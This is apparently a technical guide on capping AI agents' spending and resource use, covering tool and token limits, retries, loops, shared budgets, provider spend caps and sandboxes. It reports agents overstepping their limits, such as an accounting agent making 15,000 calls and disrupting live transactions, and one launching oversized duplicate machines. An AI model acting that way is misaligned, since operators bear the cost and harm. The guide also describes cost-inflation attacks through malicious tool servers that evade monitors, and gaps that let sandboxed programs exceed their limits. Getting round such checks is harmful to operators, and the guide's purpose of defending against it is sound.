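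Tool calls need their own cap because one model answer can request several and a tool call may use no model tokens. *AGIBenchmark* allowed 48 model calls and 64 tool calls per run. Eleven runs reached the model-call limit, and none reached the tool-call limit. Tool calls that the agent software rejected before they reached the test environment did not count toward the tool-call limit. An agent that kept making them could still reach the limits on model use or trigger a detector that ended runs after repeated identical actions or errors.

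For the repair service, a cap on tool calls does little to limit what happens inside a command. A script might download a thousand files, and the gateway would count one tool call. The sandbox has to limit the script's processor time and memory, and any paid service the script contacts also needs to be behind the gateway.

The size of each result also matters because every later call normally resends it. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) added 400 tokens of padding to the first result in a document search. Each of the three following model calls carried about 400 extra tokens, even though the later results had no padding. Accidental additions can be far larger, as in one incident in *Token Budgets* where a single image encoded as text overflowed the model's context 31 times over.

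Zhang and colleagues propose that the harness run four checks before it sends a result back to the model. The checks limit the size of the whole prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of repeated calls and total spending. They stopped all 41 recorded attacks in replay, at each of three settings. The replayed attacks could not adapt to the checks, however. An attacker who knew the growth limit could spread the padding over more calls, though the limit on total spending would still apply.

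Operators cannot count on the tools to limit their own results. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 public projects for connecting tools to agents. Only 17 had any of the four kinds of safeguard they looked for, and just one limited cost. The harnesses that use these tools may have their own limits, and Zhang and colleagues argue that limits belong there.

Deleting old results is a poor way to save tokens. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases when the harness deleted them. When ordinary code replaced each result with a short summary of its facts, they succeeded in 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. In a separate set of tasks, keeping the full results cost 21% to 30% more than keeping the summaries.

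The repair service can apply the same idea to test logs. If a log exceeds, say, 20,000 bytes, the harness saves it as a file in the sandbox and sends the model the names of the failing tests, the last lines of the log and the file's location. The model can then search the file for more detail. Each search counts as a tool call, and the size limit also applies to its result.

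## Working out total use from per-call limits

The output maximum and the size limit on tool results each apply to a single call. They also put a ceiling on the whole job, but only if something limits how many calls the job makes. If each call uses at most m tokens and the job makes at most n calls, then

total use ≤ n × m.

With an output maximum of 4,000 tokens per call, forty calls can produce at most 160,000 tokens. If nothing limits the number of calls, total output is unlimited, however small the per-call maximum is.

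In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how far an attacker can drive up total use when each answer is capped. They gave six models simple tasks that each needed one tool, and capped every answer at 16,384 tokens. When a malicious tool server drew the agents into long exchanges, the agents wrote an average of 57,255 to 90,298 tokens per query, depending on the model and the task set. Mistral Large had the biggest increase, from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. The paper presents this as a rise in cost, though it counts only output tokens. Energy use, measured separately, rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

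The agents usually still finished the task. With Llama 3.3 70B on one task set, the attack worked and the answer was correct in 96.2% of queries, against a normal success rate of 98.1%. A check of the final answer would have found nothing wrong, and three monitors that looked for suspicious behaviour each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The increase was 658-fold largely because the starting point was only 87 tokens, and a job that normally uses a million tokens could hardly grow by that factor. But the experiment shows that a cap on each answer does not limit total use.

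### Growing input

Output is usually the smaller part of the total. *The Harness Effect* (2026) puts the ratio of input to output tokens near 100 to 1 for agents in production, because each call resends the history.

Suppose a repair job with long test logs sends 10,000 tokens in its first call and 3,000 more in each later call than in the one before. Call number k sends 10,000 + 3,000(k − 1) tokens, so n calls together send

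10,000n + 3,000 × n(n − 1)/2.

Forty calls send 400,000 + 2,340,000 = 2.74 million tokens. The largest call sends only 127,000, so a limit of 130,000 per call would never take effect. The job has sent 989,000 tokens after 23 calls, and the 24th takes it past the service's limit of 1,000,000. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so eighty calls would send 10.28 million tokens, almost four times as many as forty.

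Small differences in how an agent works therefore produce large differences in use. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same coding task took from 7 to 18 calls with the same settings. At the growth rate above, 7 calls would send a total of 133,000 tokens and 18 would send 639,000.

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for calculating how many tokens one step adds to the rest of a job. If a step leaves g extra tokens in the history and n more calls follow, those calls send n × g extra tokens in total. For example, a 6,000-token log that arrives after the fifth of forty calls is sent with each of the remaining 35, which adds 210,000 tokens to the job.

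Caching lowers the cost of input, but the cost still grows faster than the number of calls. At the repair service's price of $2 per million input tokens, with cached input at a tenth of that, the input for forty calls costs about $0.78 instead of $5.48. With caching, the input for eighty calls costs $2.50, more than three times as much as for forty.

A harness can stop the growth by capping each call's input at W tokens, for example by summarizing older messages. Total input over n calls is then at most n × W. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the example of a conversation that adds 500 tokens per turn. Resending the whole conversation each turn uses about 6 times as many tokens as a fixed 4,000-token input after 100 turns, and about 13 times as many after 200.

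A fixed size suits the repair service less well. To guarantee that forty calls fit within 1,000,000 tokens, each call's input and output together would have to stay within 25,000 tokens, which may be too little for work on a large program. If a model writes the summaries, the calls used to write them count too.

### Retries

When a call fails, several layers of software may each retry it. Suppose the harness, the gateway and the library that contacts the provider each make up to three attempts. Each attempt by one layer can trigger three by the next, so one call can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts, and forty calls can become 1,080. Operators should also check whether a setting counts the first attempt. "Three retries" often means four attempts in total, and three layers of four attempts make 64.

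A developer's account on DZone describes this happening to an online ordering system. When the inventory service slowed down, the layers above it began to retry each other's retries. A single customer click produced between nine and 27 calls to the slow service, and the retries caused a partial outage.

Some attempts use no tokens. Providers normally don't charge for a request they refuse immediately, but they may bill for one that times out. The gateway has to count its own retries as well as those it receives, and it can count retries made between itself and the provider only if the library reports them.

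The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* advises developers to choose that layer and cap the number of attempts. If only the harness retries, and it attempts each call at most three times, forty calls produce at most 120 attempts. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the default retry mode in its software development kits also has a quota that limits retries when many requests are failing.

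### Loops without a limit

Some programs have no limit on attempts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches an agent's source code for loops that can keep making model or tool calls without a guaranteed stop. The researchers ran it on 6,549 public projects. It reported 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects.

Seventeen of the 68 were unlimited retries. Another 16 were loops that ran as long as the model kept calling tools, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. When the model returns an empty answer, one example assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for "a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If the answers stay empty, it keeps calling, with a longer history each time.

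Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but that is a minimum. The tool missed at least seven loops that other methods found, and it covers only Python programs that use one of eight agent frameworks. However, the study examined code without running it, so it shows that these loops could continue indefinitely but not how often they do.

Several of these frameworks already offer a limit on turns or iterations, but developers had left it out, switched it off or put it in the wrong place. A loop that exits only when the model produces a certain answer still needs this limit, because the model may never produce that answer.

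The model's context window, the most text it can process at once, is also a poor substitute. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the growing job above could make 64 calls and send almost 6.7 million tokens before a call was too large to fit. A harness that summarizes old messages would remove that stopping point.

### Helpers

An agent may be able to start other agents to work on parts of a job. If each agent may start three helpers, and helpers may do the same down to three levels below the first agent, the job can have

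1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents.

A fourth level would bring the number to 121. The limit of three also has to cover all the helpers an agent ever starts. If it covers only those running at the same time, an agent can start three more each time the previous three finish, for as long as the job lasts.

The next table shows how the multipliers combine. It starts with the growing job, then adds an allowance of forty calls for each agent, and then 27 attempts for each call, with every attempt using the full input.

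| What the limits allow | Attempts | Input tokens at most |
|---|---|---|
| one agent, forty calls | 40 | 2.74 million |
| the same for each of 40 agents | 1,600 | 109.6 million |
| the same with up to 27 attempts per call | 43,200 | 2.96 billion |

At $2 per million, the last row comes to about $5,900 for one job. A real job is unlikely to reach that, because almost every attempt would have to fail in the most expensive way. But the operator who set these limits saw only small numbers: three helpers, three levels, three attempts and forty calls.

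### Rates

How much use a rate limit allows over a given time depends on how the limiter works. Many limiters use a token bucket, which holds up to b permits and gains r per minute until it is full. Each unit of use takes one permit, and when the bucket is empty, the limiter delays or rejects further use. Engineers call these permits tokens. They are distinct from the model's tokens, though a gateway can require one permit for each model token.

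At the start of any period, the bucket holds at most b permits, and over T minutes it gains at most rT. Use during the period therefore cannot exceed

b + rT.

*RFC 2211 Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard, sets the same rule for data sent over a network. At the first section's rate of 100,000 tokens a minute, or 144 million a day, a bucket of 100,000 tokens raises the daily maximum only to 144.1 million, so the bucket's size has little effect on total use over long periods.

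The choice of limiter does matter over short periods. A simpler limiter resets its counter at the start of each minute, so a job can use 100,000 tokens in the last second of one minute and another 100,000 in the first second of the next. The token bucket would allow about 103,000 in those two seconds.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute from Claude Fable 5.2 for an organization on the lowest standard tier. The organization may also send 500,000 input tokens a minute, not counting cached input. If 80% of its input comes from the cache, it can send 2.5 million input tokens a minute in total, though it still pays a reduced rate for the cached part.

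Slow spending can add up without reaching a rate limit. Ye and Tan describe an incident in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and cost $47,000, an average of about $3 a minute. If the spending was fairly even, a limit of $5 a minute would never have taken effect.

Because the repair job has a 30-minute deadline, a rate limit could also hold it to 1,000,000 tokens. If its largest call uses 130,000 tokens, the bucket must hold at least that many, or the call could never run. A bucket of that size leaves 870,000 tokens for the refill over 30 minutes, or 29,000 a minute. The rate limit works as a backstop but is a poor main limit, because the job's later, larger calls would each wait several minutes for the bucket to refill.

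### Limits that reset

If the counter for a 1,000,000-token limit resets to zero four times, the service can use up to 5,000,000 tokens in total. Resets are easy to overlook because the limit works correctly between them.

The most common cause is probably a counter in the harness's memory. If the harness crashes at 900,000 tokens and a supervisor restarts it, the new copy starts counting from zero. A limit attached to an access key has the same weakness if the agent, or a script it writes, can obtain another key. Anthropic avoids this by setting its rate limits for the whole organization, although most models or groups of models have separate allowances. On the lowest standard tier, a gateway that switches between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 whenever one of them reaches its limit can receive 500,000 output tokens a minute, 100,000 from Fable and 400,000 from Opus.

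A limit can also reset inside a program. Hou and colleagues describe an agent with a cap on its turns, running inside a loop that repeats until an evaluator accepts the result. The cap resets on each pass, so if the agent is allowed ten turns per pass and the number of passes is unlimited, the total number of turns is unlimited too.

New jobs cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the repair service starts a job whenever somebody reports a failing test, and the agent can file these reports. Each job may stay within 1,000,000 tokens while the chain of jobs continues indefinitely. A spending cap at the provider would eventually stop the chain, but that cap also resets every month.

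The one-time grants in *Bounded Autonomy* prevent budget resets within a job. An operator can apply the same principle to the whole service by attaching the limit to something that must not multiply, such as the user's original request or the paying customer, and by storing the remaining budget where it survives a restart.

### One budget for every part

The five multipliers no longer affect the total if every model call draws from one budget. The first agent, its helpers, the retries and any jobs they start all reduce the same balance, and the gateway rejects any call that would exceed it. The total is then at most B, the size of the budget. The budget also limits the number of calls. If every call sends at least 10,000 tokens, a budget of 1,000,000 tokens allows at most 100 calls, however many agents make them.

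For this to work, the gateway has to know which job each call belongs to. It can issue a credential for the job when the user's request arrives and give every helper a credential tied to the same budget. It should not rely on a job number that the agent fills in, since a wrong number would count the call against another job's budget or open a new one.

Ye and Tan state the requirement as a conservation law. For each resource, the combined use of all agents must not exceed the budget of the whole system:

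c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B,

where cⱼ is what agent j has used. An agent that delegates work also divides its budget, and the budgets it hands out must not add up to more than its own.

The rule about dividing budgets does not establish the law by itself, because it leaves out what the delegating agent uses. Suppose an agent with 1,000,000 tokens gives all of them to its helpers and then uses 1,000,000 itself. If agents on every level but the last do the same, four levels can use 4,000,000 tokens without any agent handing out too much. The tokens an agent gives away have to leave its own balance, so that

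own use + budgets given to helpers ≤ own budget.

If each agent's own use plus the budgets it grants to helpers stays within the budget it received, the total use of the whole tree cannot exceed the first agent's budget. Each helper's budget comes out of the budget of the agent above it.

Ye and Tan tested the law on a research pipeline in which one agent gathered material on a topic, a second analysed it and a third wrote a report. They ran the pipeline on 50 topics from technology, science, business, health and society, each with and without budgets. With budgets, the three agents could receive at most 100,000 tokens in total, and the first could make at most six web searches.

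The paper reports no violations of the law in the 50 budgeted runs. However, the software checked the sum of the budgets when it assigned them. A program that cannot assign more than the total will always pass this check, so the 50 runs provide little evidence about actual use. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two agents had used the remaining 60,000 in full, the run would have reached 116,000 tokens even though every allocation was correct.

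The overrun happened because the monitor added up tokens after each action. Ye and Tan acknowledge that it cannot stop a single large call from exceeding the budget. A law about allocations limits use only if each agent is kept within its allocation. Reserving tokens before the call, as described in the previous section, would have done this and prevented the overrun, provided the model respected its output maximum.

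The budgets may also have made the results more consistent. The variance of the quality scores was 26.7 times lower with budgets than without, but most of that gap came from one unbudgeted run that failed badly. Without that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower.

### Fixed shares or a common pool

An operator can divide the total budget among the agents in advance or let them all draw from a common pool. Ye and Tan describe dividing it equally, in proportion to how hard each part of the task looks, or according to what the agents request. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. When an agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a pool for the others to use.

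Shares are hard to size because use varies so much. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs. The most expensive run of a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Human experts' difficulty ratings predicted use only weakly, so they are a poor basis for setting shares. Agents' own requests are not much better, because the models' forecasts had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low.

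Suppose four helpers share 1,000,000 tokens and need 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and 450,000, which leaves 100,000 to spare. The table compares two simple arrangements with a mixed one, first when the fourth helper works normally and then when it gets stuck in a loop.

| Arrangement | Fourth helper works normally | Fourth helper loops |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 each | it stops 200,000 short while the others leave 300,000 unused | the others finish |
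| common pool | all four finish | the others may get nothing |
| 150,000 each and a pool of 400,000 | all four finish | it takes up to 550,000, and the third may stop 50,000 short |

Network engineers faced the same choice. Wroclawski warns against pooling all streams of traffic without protecting those that stay within their limits from those that send too much. Giving each stream its own queue provides that protection but loses the efficiency of sharing.

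The mixed arrangement seems the best default for helpers that run at the same time. It limits the damage from a loop and wastes less than fixed shares, but it needs a gateway that can update the shared balance safely. For helpers that run one after another, as in the research pipeline, returning unused tokens to the pool gives much of the same benefit, but it cannot help an early helper that needs more than its share.

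A forecast that improves during a job could help decide which jobs get more tokens. For GPT-5.4 on software repairs, Ouyang and colleagues' forecasts made before a job began missed the total by 144,000 tokens on average. Forecasts of the remaining use, updated as calls finished, missed by 80,000, partly because less of the job was left to predict. In a replay of recorded jobs, a policy based on these forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget while completing the same share of jobs. The saving may differ in live use, because a replay cannot show how agents would have reacted to a changed budget.

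More tokens do not always help, which is a reason to cap what one agent can take from the pool. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs more often returned to files they had already viewed and edited. A helper that asks for a third top-up may be working on a hard problem or repeating earlier work.

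The size of the total matters because an attack can use all of it. Zhou and colleagues tested their attack against per-session caps on tokens and tool calls. The caps bounded the worst case, but the attack still succeeded in most runs by using up whatever they allowed. If a normal repair job uses 200,000 tokens and its budget is 1,000,000, an attacker or a faulty loop can still waste 800,000 on every job. An operator who runs different kinds of jobs can reduce this waste by setting a separate total for each kind, based on its measured use, instead of one total large enough for the hardest.

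## Setting spending caps with the provider

The repair service might pay for web searches, file storage and a rented machine for a large build, none of which a token budget covers. Money is the only unit that all these expenses share. Request counts are a poor substitute because a five-word prompt can start a long and expensive operation, as Nambi (2026) explains in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. A provider prices everything it sells, so it can apply one spending cap to different kinds of use, but that cap cannot cover what the customer buys from other companies.

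### Alerts, caps and accounts that refill

A spend alert only sends a message, while a spend cap makes the provider refuse or stop further use. A prepaid account also stops working when its credit runs out, unless the customer has turned on automatic recharging. An automatic recharge of $50 whenever the balance runs low does not limit total spending.

Labels such as "budget" and "limit" do not reliably show whether a provider will block requests or only send notifications. In May 2024, OpenAI's settings page said that it would reject requests once a project passed its monthly cap, according to Willison (2024). A customer later reported in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI added hard spend limits on July 22, 2026, according to its *Changelog*.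 A customer who enters a monthly amount also has to turn on "Enforce a hard limit", or requests will continue past that amount.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

Google Cloud released spend caps as a public preview on July 28, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. The eligible services are the Gemini API, the Agent Platform, and Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, which run customers' programs. An operator who uses two of these services in each of three projects needs six caps, and the total spending limit is their sum.

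To act quickly, Google usually compares the cap with an estimate based on list prices. A customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would therefore lose access after about $800 of actual charges. For services without a fast estimate, Google uses the actual costs, which can take more than 24 hours to appear.

When spending passes the cap, Google blocks new requests to that service in that project. It still completes requests already in progress and bills for them. Charges also continue for storage, machines that are already running, and fixed commitments such as reserved capacity.

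The block ends automatically at the start of the next month. If nobody has fixed the fault by then, a loop that used up a $1,000 cap on October 31 can spend another $1,000 on November 1. Nambi writes that the block stays until someone lifts it by hand, but this contradicts the documentation.

An owner can also lift the block early, but the cap then does not trigger again that month unless the owner raises its amount. Suppose a $1,000 cap stops the repair service on the 10th, and an engineer lifts the block to get customers working again. The service then has no active cap for the next three weeks unless the engineer raises the amount, for example to $1,300. Google does not allow this change while the block is in force, so the engineer should make it immediately after lifting the block.

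### AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic

AWS announced its spending limits in September 2026 and has so far released them to a limited number of customers. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Anthropic's documentation describe narrower controls, which stop requests to models but not rented machines.

| Company | What one cap can cover | What happens at the cap | How use resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | one service in one project | new requests to that service fail | next month, or when an owner lifts the cap |
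| AWS | one project | all the project's resources stop | when the owner raises the limit |
| OpenAI | an organization, a project or an API key | requests fail | next month, or when someone raises or removes the limit |
| Anthropic | an organization or a workspace within it | requests fail | next month, or with a higher limit |

The AWS limit is the broadest, and reaching it has the most serious consequences. If the owner does nothing for 90 days after a pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS intends the limits mainly for experiments and learning, and for production systems only where a brief pause is acceptable.

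AWS also requires the limit to be at least $20 or a cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. A high bill in the previous month raises the minimum, so an owner who has just had a runaway job may not be able to choose a low limit.

Three optional AWS controls act earlier. AWS can stop new resources from launching about seven days before the project is forecast to reach its limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive active ones about four days before. To pause a rented server, AWS saves copies of its disks and then terminates the machine. To pause reserved model capacity, it deletes the reservation, along with the weights of any model the customer has customized. Because these controls depend on a forecast several days ahead, they can't act in time if a job spends the whole limit in an hour.

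When a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic reaches a spend limit, requests fail with error 429, the same error used for ordinary rate limits. Anthropic adds a separate code, `enforced_spend_limit_reached`, and omits the header that specifies when to retry. OpenAI also has separate codes for its different spend limits. The harness should check the code and, if a spend limit has been reached, end the job instead of retrying.

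One looping job can use up any of these monthly caps and stop every other customer's job, so the repair service still needs its per-job budget at the gateway.

### Overshoot is spending rate times delay

A provider needs time to add up charges and pass the result to the systems that accept requests. Until it does, spending continues:

overshoot = spending rate × delay + cost of calls still running.

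*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, describes a case that shows how large the first term can get. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A financial company's agent for correcting anomalies in its accounts came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent, which was not under attack, kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It also had permission to write to the billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

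That is at least $833 a minute, or about $3.30 a call, so each call cost more than the whole forty-call repair job. When Google introduced spend caps in AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, in March 2026, it said that caps took effect about ten minutes late and that users were responsible for charges in that time (PPC Land, 2026). With a $1,000 cap and that delay, the company would have paid about $9,300 instead of $50,000, including about $8,300 charged after it reached the cap.

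Billing data can be much slower than that. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) puts the lag at AWS at up to 24 hours and says AWS Budgets, the company's older budget tool, works from the delayed data. It describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month, until attackers took access keys from one of the agency's servers and spent $14,000 on Claude models in a day. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports larger thefts, with more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges from stolen access to AI models.

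| Case | Spending per minute | Overshoot with a 10-minute delay | Overshoot with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| accounting agent | $833 | $8,300 | $1.2 million, if it had continued |
| stolen model access, at $100,000 a day | $69 | $690 | $100,000 |
| three-person agency | $10 | $97 | $14,000 |

These figures assume steady spending. Real spending probably comes in bursts, so the rate at the moment the cap is reached could be higher.

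AWS's documentation for the new limits doesn't specify the delay. It calls them a type of AWS Budget, so customers should plan for a delay of up to a day until AWS publishes a figure. OpenAI says only that spending can "slightly exceed" the limit. Nambi says Google Cloud's caps for AI services trigger "within minutes".

A customer can lower the spending rate but cannot shorten the provider's delay. If rate limits hold the repair service to 500,000 input tokens and 50,000 output tokens a minute, it can spend at most $1.50 a minute at the example's invented prices. That limits spending to $15 during a ten-minute delay and $2,160 over a full day.

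The equivalent for rented machines is a rule against launching expensive ones. InfoQ describes an agent with full AWS access that had to scan a small hobbyist network. It chose five machines with 48 processors each, then launched duplicates of the setup. The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531. Other members of the network thought a $5-a-month server could have done the work. An AWS policy can block large machine types. AWS also logs each launch within minutes, so a launch alert can arrive long before a cost alert.

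### Limits that rise automatically

Providers also assign each account a spending limit, usually based on its payment history, and they may raise it without asking. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that an attacker found a program that Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, had published months earlier and sent more than 60,000 requests through it. Davies had set a budget of about $7, but it was only an alert and didn't stop the spending. His account's tier had a $2,000 limit, but when spending crossed $1,000 during the attack, Google moved the account up a tier, to a limit between $20,000 and $100,000. The bill came to about $18,400, which Google appears to have waived.

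Other companies also raise limits automatically. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, organizations move to higher usage tiers as their spending grows. Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* says the company assigns tiers automatically. Customers who use Anthropic's platform through AWS can move up as they build a record of paid invoices.

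An assigned limit that rises with spending makes sense for a growing business, but a thief's heavy spending can look much like growth. Operators should therefore set their own limit instead of relying on the assigned one. OpenAI treats the two limits as separate controls, and Google's AI Studio caps stay at the chosen amount until the developer changes them. Anthropic lets an organization set a monthly limit below its tier's cap.

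### Whether hard caps should be the default

Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that services billed by use should stop at a set amount unless the customer chooses otherwise. Coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and a warning email does not help a customer who is asleep when it arrives. Customers who want no cap could tick a box accepting responsibility for the charges.

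The main objection is that a cap can take a working business offline. A shop might hit its cap at noon on its busiest day of the year and lose far more in sales than the extra computing would have cost. An attacker could also cause an outage by sending enough requests to use up the cap. Willison expects that most businesses would still prefer errors to a surprise bill of over $10,000, but that is a guess, and a business's preference must depend on what an hour offline would cost it.

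A default cap is most justified for customers who have never thought about setting one. Davies found nine safety features that could have helped, all switched off by default. A cap at ten times its normal bill would have done the three-person agency little harm. A $150 cap would have held the loss to about $250 with a ten-minute delay, but might have saved nothing with billing data a day late, so a hard default cap is worth much less without fast enforcement.

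Some providers already let an established business limit spending without shutting everything down. Vercel, which hosts websites, sends notices at 50%, 75% and 100% of an amount the customer sets, and can also call a program the customer has written. Pausing the sites is optional, so that program could instead switch off an expensive feature and keep the rest of the site working. Google's narrow caps can similarly stop the Gemini API while leaving the customer's other services running.

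The repair service could run its experiments in one project with a low cap and serve paying customers from another with a much higher cap. A runaway experiment then wouldn't interrupt customers, and someone would have time to respond to alerts before the higher cap took effect. An organization-wide cap should be high enough that experiments alone cannot reach it.

### Placing the cap below the true limit

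Google Cloud advises setting the cap slightly below the most the customer can afford. How far below depends on the possible overshoot and on any charges the cap does not stop:

cap = true limit − (highest spending rate × delay) − calls still running − other charges.

Suppose the repair service can afford $5,000 a month, and its rate limits hold model spending to $20 a minute. It sets aside $400 to cover a 20-minute delay, twice Google's figure for AI Studio. It sets aside another $26 for calls still running when the cap takes effect, since there may be up to 200 of them, costing at most 13 cents each. Storage and machines outside the cap cost $10 a day, or $310 in a 31-day month. The cap should then be no higher than $4,264. If the service buys from two providers, their caps have to share that amount, with a separate allowance for each provider's delay. AWS applies its limits before tax,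 so its customers should also subtract tax.

Sometimes no cap is low enough. With a day's delay, spending at $20 a minute can add up to $28,800. At the accounting agent's rate, 20 minutes would cost almost $17,000. In either case, the operator has to lower the maximum spending rate or refuse calls at the gateway before they cost anything.

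## Choosing a sandbox and reading what its proofs guarantee

On the operator's own machines, where a provider's spending cap does not apply, the repair service relies on the kernel's CPU, memory and process limits. A program that breaks out of its sandbox also escapes those limits. The choice of sandbox determines how much code must be free of exploitable bugs for the budget to hold. It also affects which work counts toward the job's limits and how much the sandbox slows the job down.

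### Four kinds of sandbox

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes that see only their own files, network and process list. Control groups cap their processor time and memory. All containers on a machine share one kernel, which programs reach through system calls, such as requests to open a file or send data. A bug in any part of the kernel that those calls can reach may let a program escape its container. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and cites a public list that shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

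Containers usually start in under a second, and their programs run fast because they run directly on the processor. But the kernel does some work for a container without counting it toward the container's limits. When a network packet arrives, the kernel interrupts whichever program is running and may count the time spent handling the packet against that program. When a program crashes, the kernel can start a crash-reporting tool outside the container's control group. Xing Gao and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program in a container could exploit gaps like these to use up to 200 times the container's CPU limit.

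Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. This kernel is an ordinary process written in Go, a memory-safe language. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a restricted set of requests to Linux. An attacker normally has to take over gVisor's kernel, then find a Linux bug that those requests can reach.

The operator caps a gVisor sandbox with the same control groups. gVisor does much of the kernel's work, including most network processing, inside the job's own group, so more of that work counts toward the job's limits. If a separate helper process opens files for the sandbox, the operator should check that the helper belongs to the same group.

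Calculations run at nearly full speed under gVisor, but system calls take longer. In 2019, Ethan Young and colleagues found that simple calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, while opening and closing a file on an external file system took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked both system-call interception and file handling, so the slowdown is probably smaller now. Installing a package with thousands of small files is still worth testing before choosing gVisor.

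Firecracker gives each job a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. AWS uses it to run customers' programs in Lambda and Fargate (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). To escape, a program that takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the processor's virtualization features, the host kernel's support for virtual machines, or the few devices that Firecracker emulates. AWS's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, could start a guest in 125 ms, and added less than 5 MB of memory per machine, not counting the guest's own.

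The operator sets the virtual machine's processor count and memory when it starts, then puts the whole machine in a control group. The group needs a somewhat higher memory limit than the guest. If both limits are 4 GiB, Firecracker's own memory can push the group over, and the host may kill the entire virtual machine instead of one test worker. The operator has to set the limit of 256 processes inside the guest, because the host counts only Firecracker's few threads.

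A guest also tends to keep memory after its programs have freed it. The estimate that 300 bursty jobs could share a 128 GB machine, from the section on operating-system limits, depends on each job returning its memory after a burst. With Firecracker, the operator has to arrange this, for example with a "balloon" device that reclaims unused memory from the guest. Otherwise, the machine may hold few more jobs than if each one reserved its peak memory.

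WebAssembly restricts a program's instructions so that it can use only its own region of memory and call only the outside functions that the host provides. The operator has to trust the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code, the runtime that manages the program, and those host functions. The host sets a maximum size for the memory region and limits execution with fuel or a deadline. Fuel doesn't cover the processor time used to compile the program, so a service that accepts strangers' programs should cap compilation separately.

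| Sandbox | Code that must be trusted | CPU and memory caps | Work that may go uncounted | Speed and start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| container | the whole Linux kernel and the container software | control groups | packet handling, crash tools, services outside the group | full speed; usually under a second |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the part of Linux it can reach | control groups | helpers outside the group, some of the host's packet handling | slow system calls; starts about as fast as a container |
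| Firecracker | virtualization hardware, host kernel, Firecracker | size of the virtual machine, plus control groups | the host's handling of network and disk traffic | near full speed; roughly an eighth of a second for a minimal guest |
| WebAssembly | compiler, runtime and host functions | maximum memory, fuel or deadline | compilation and host functions | often slower than native code; microseconds if already compiled |

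The repair service runs code from strangers' repositories, so a plain container is a weak choice. Firecracker suits the service best, since test suites open many files and need a full Linux system. gVisor is a reasonable alternative on rented machines that cannot run virtual machines. WebAssembly is an option only for small helper functions.

### What the seL4 proofs establish

gVisor and Firecracker give an attacker less code to work with, but both still depend on a Linux kernel that nobody has proved correct. The main attempt to replace trust in a kernel with proof is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full control of the processor, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, according to Heiser, one of its creators.

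The central proof is of functional correctness. Researchers wrote a precise specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the kernel's C code always does exactly that. For example, if the specification calls for an error and no other change when a program asks for memory it has no right to use, the proof covers every such request, while testing can cover only some of them. The proof also rules out crashes and the memory errors that attackers commonly exploit, provided its assumptions hold.

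A compiler could still introduce a mistake when it turns the C code into machine instructions, so a separate set of tools proves that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code does.

However, a kernel is correct if it behaves as specified, even if the specification lets one program overwrite another's data. Researchers therefore proved three further properties about the specification. Two of these are integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that it cannot learn information without permission. Blocking direct reads is not enough for confidentiality, because two programs might pass a secret through something they can both observe, such as whether an operation fails when a shared table is full. *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (microkerneldude, 2021) explains that the confidentiality proof rules out such covert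 storage channels.

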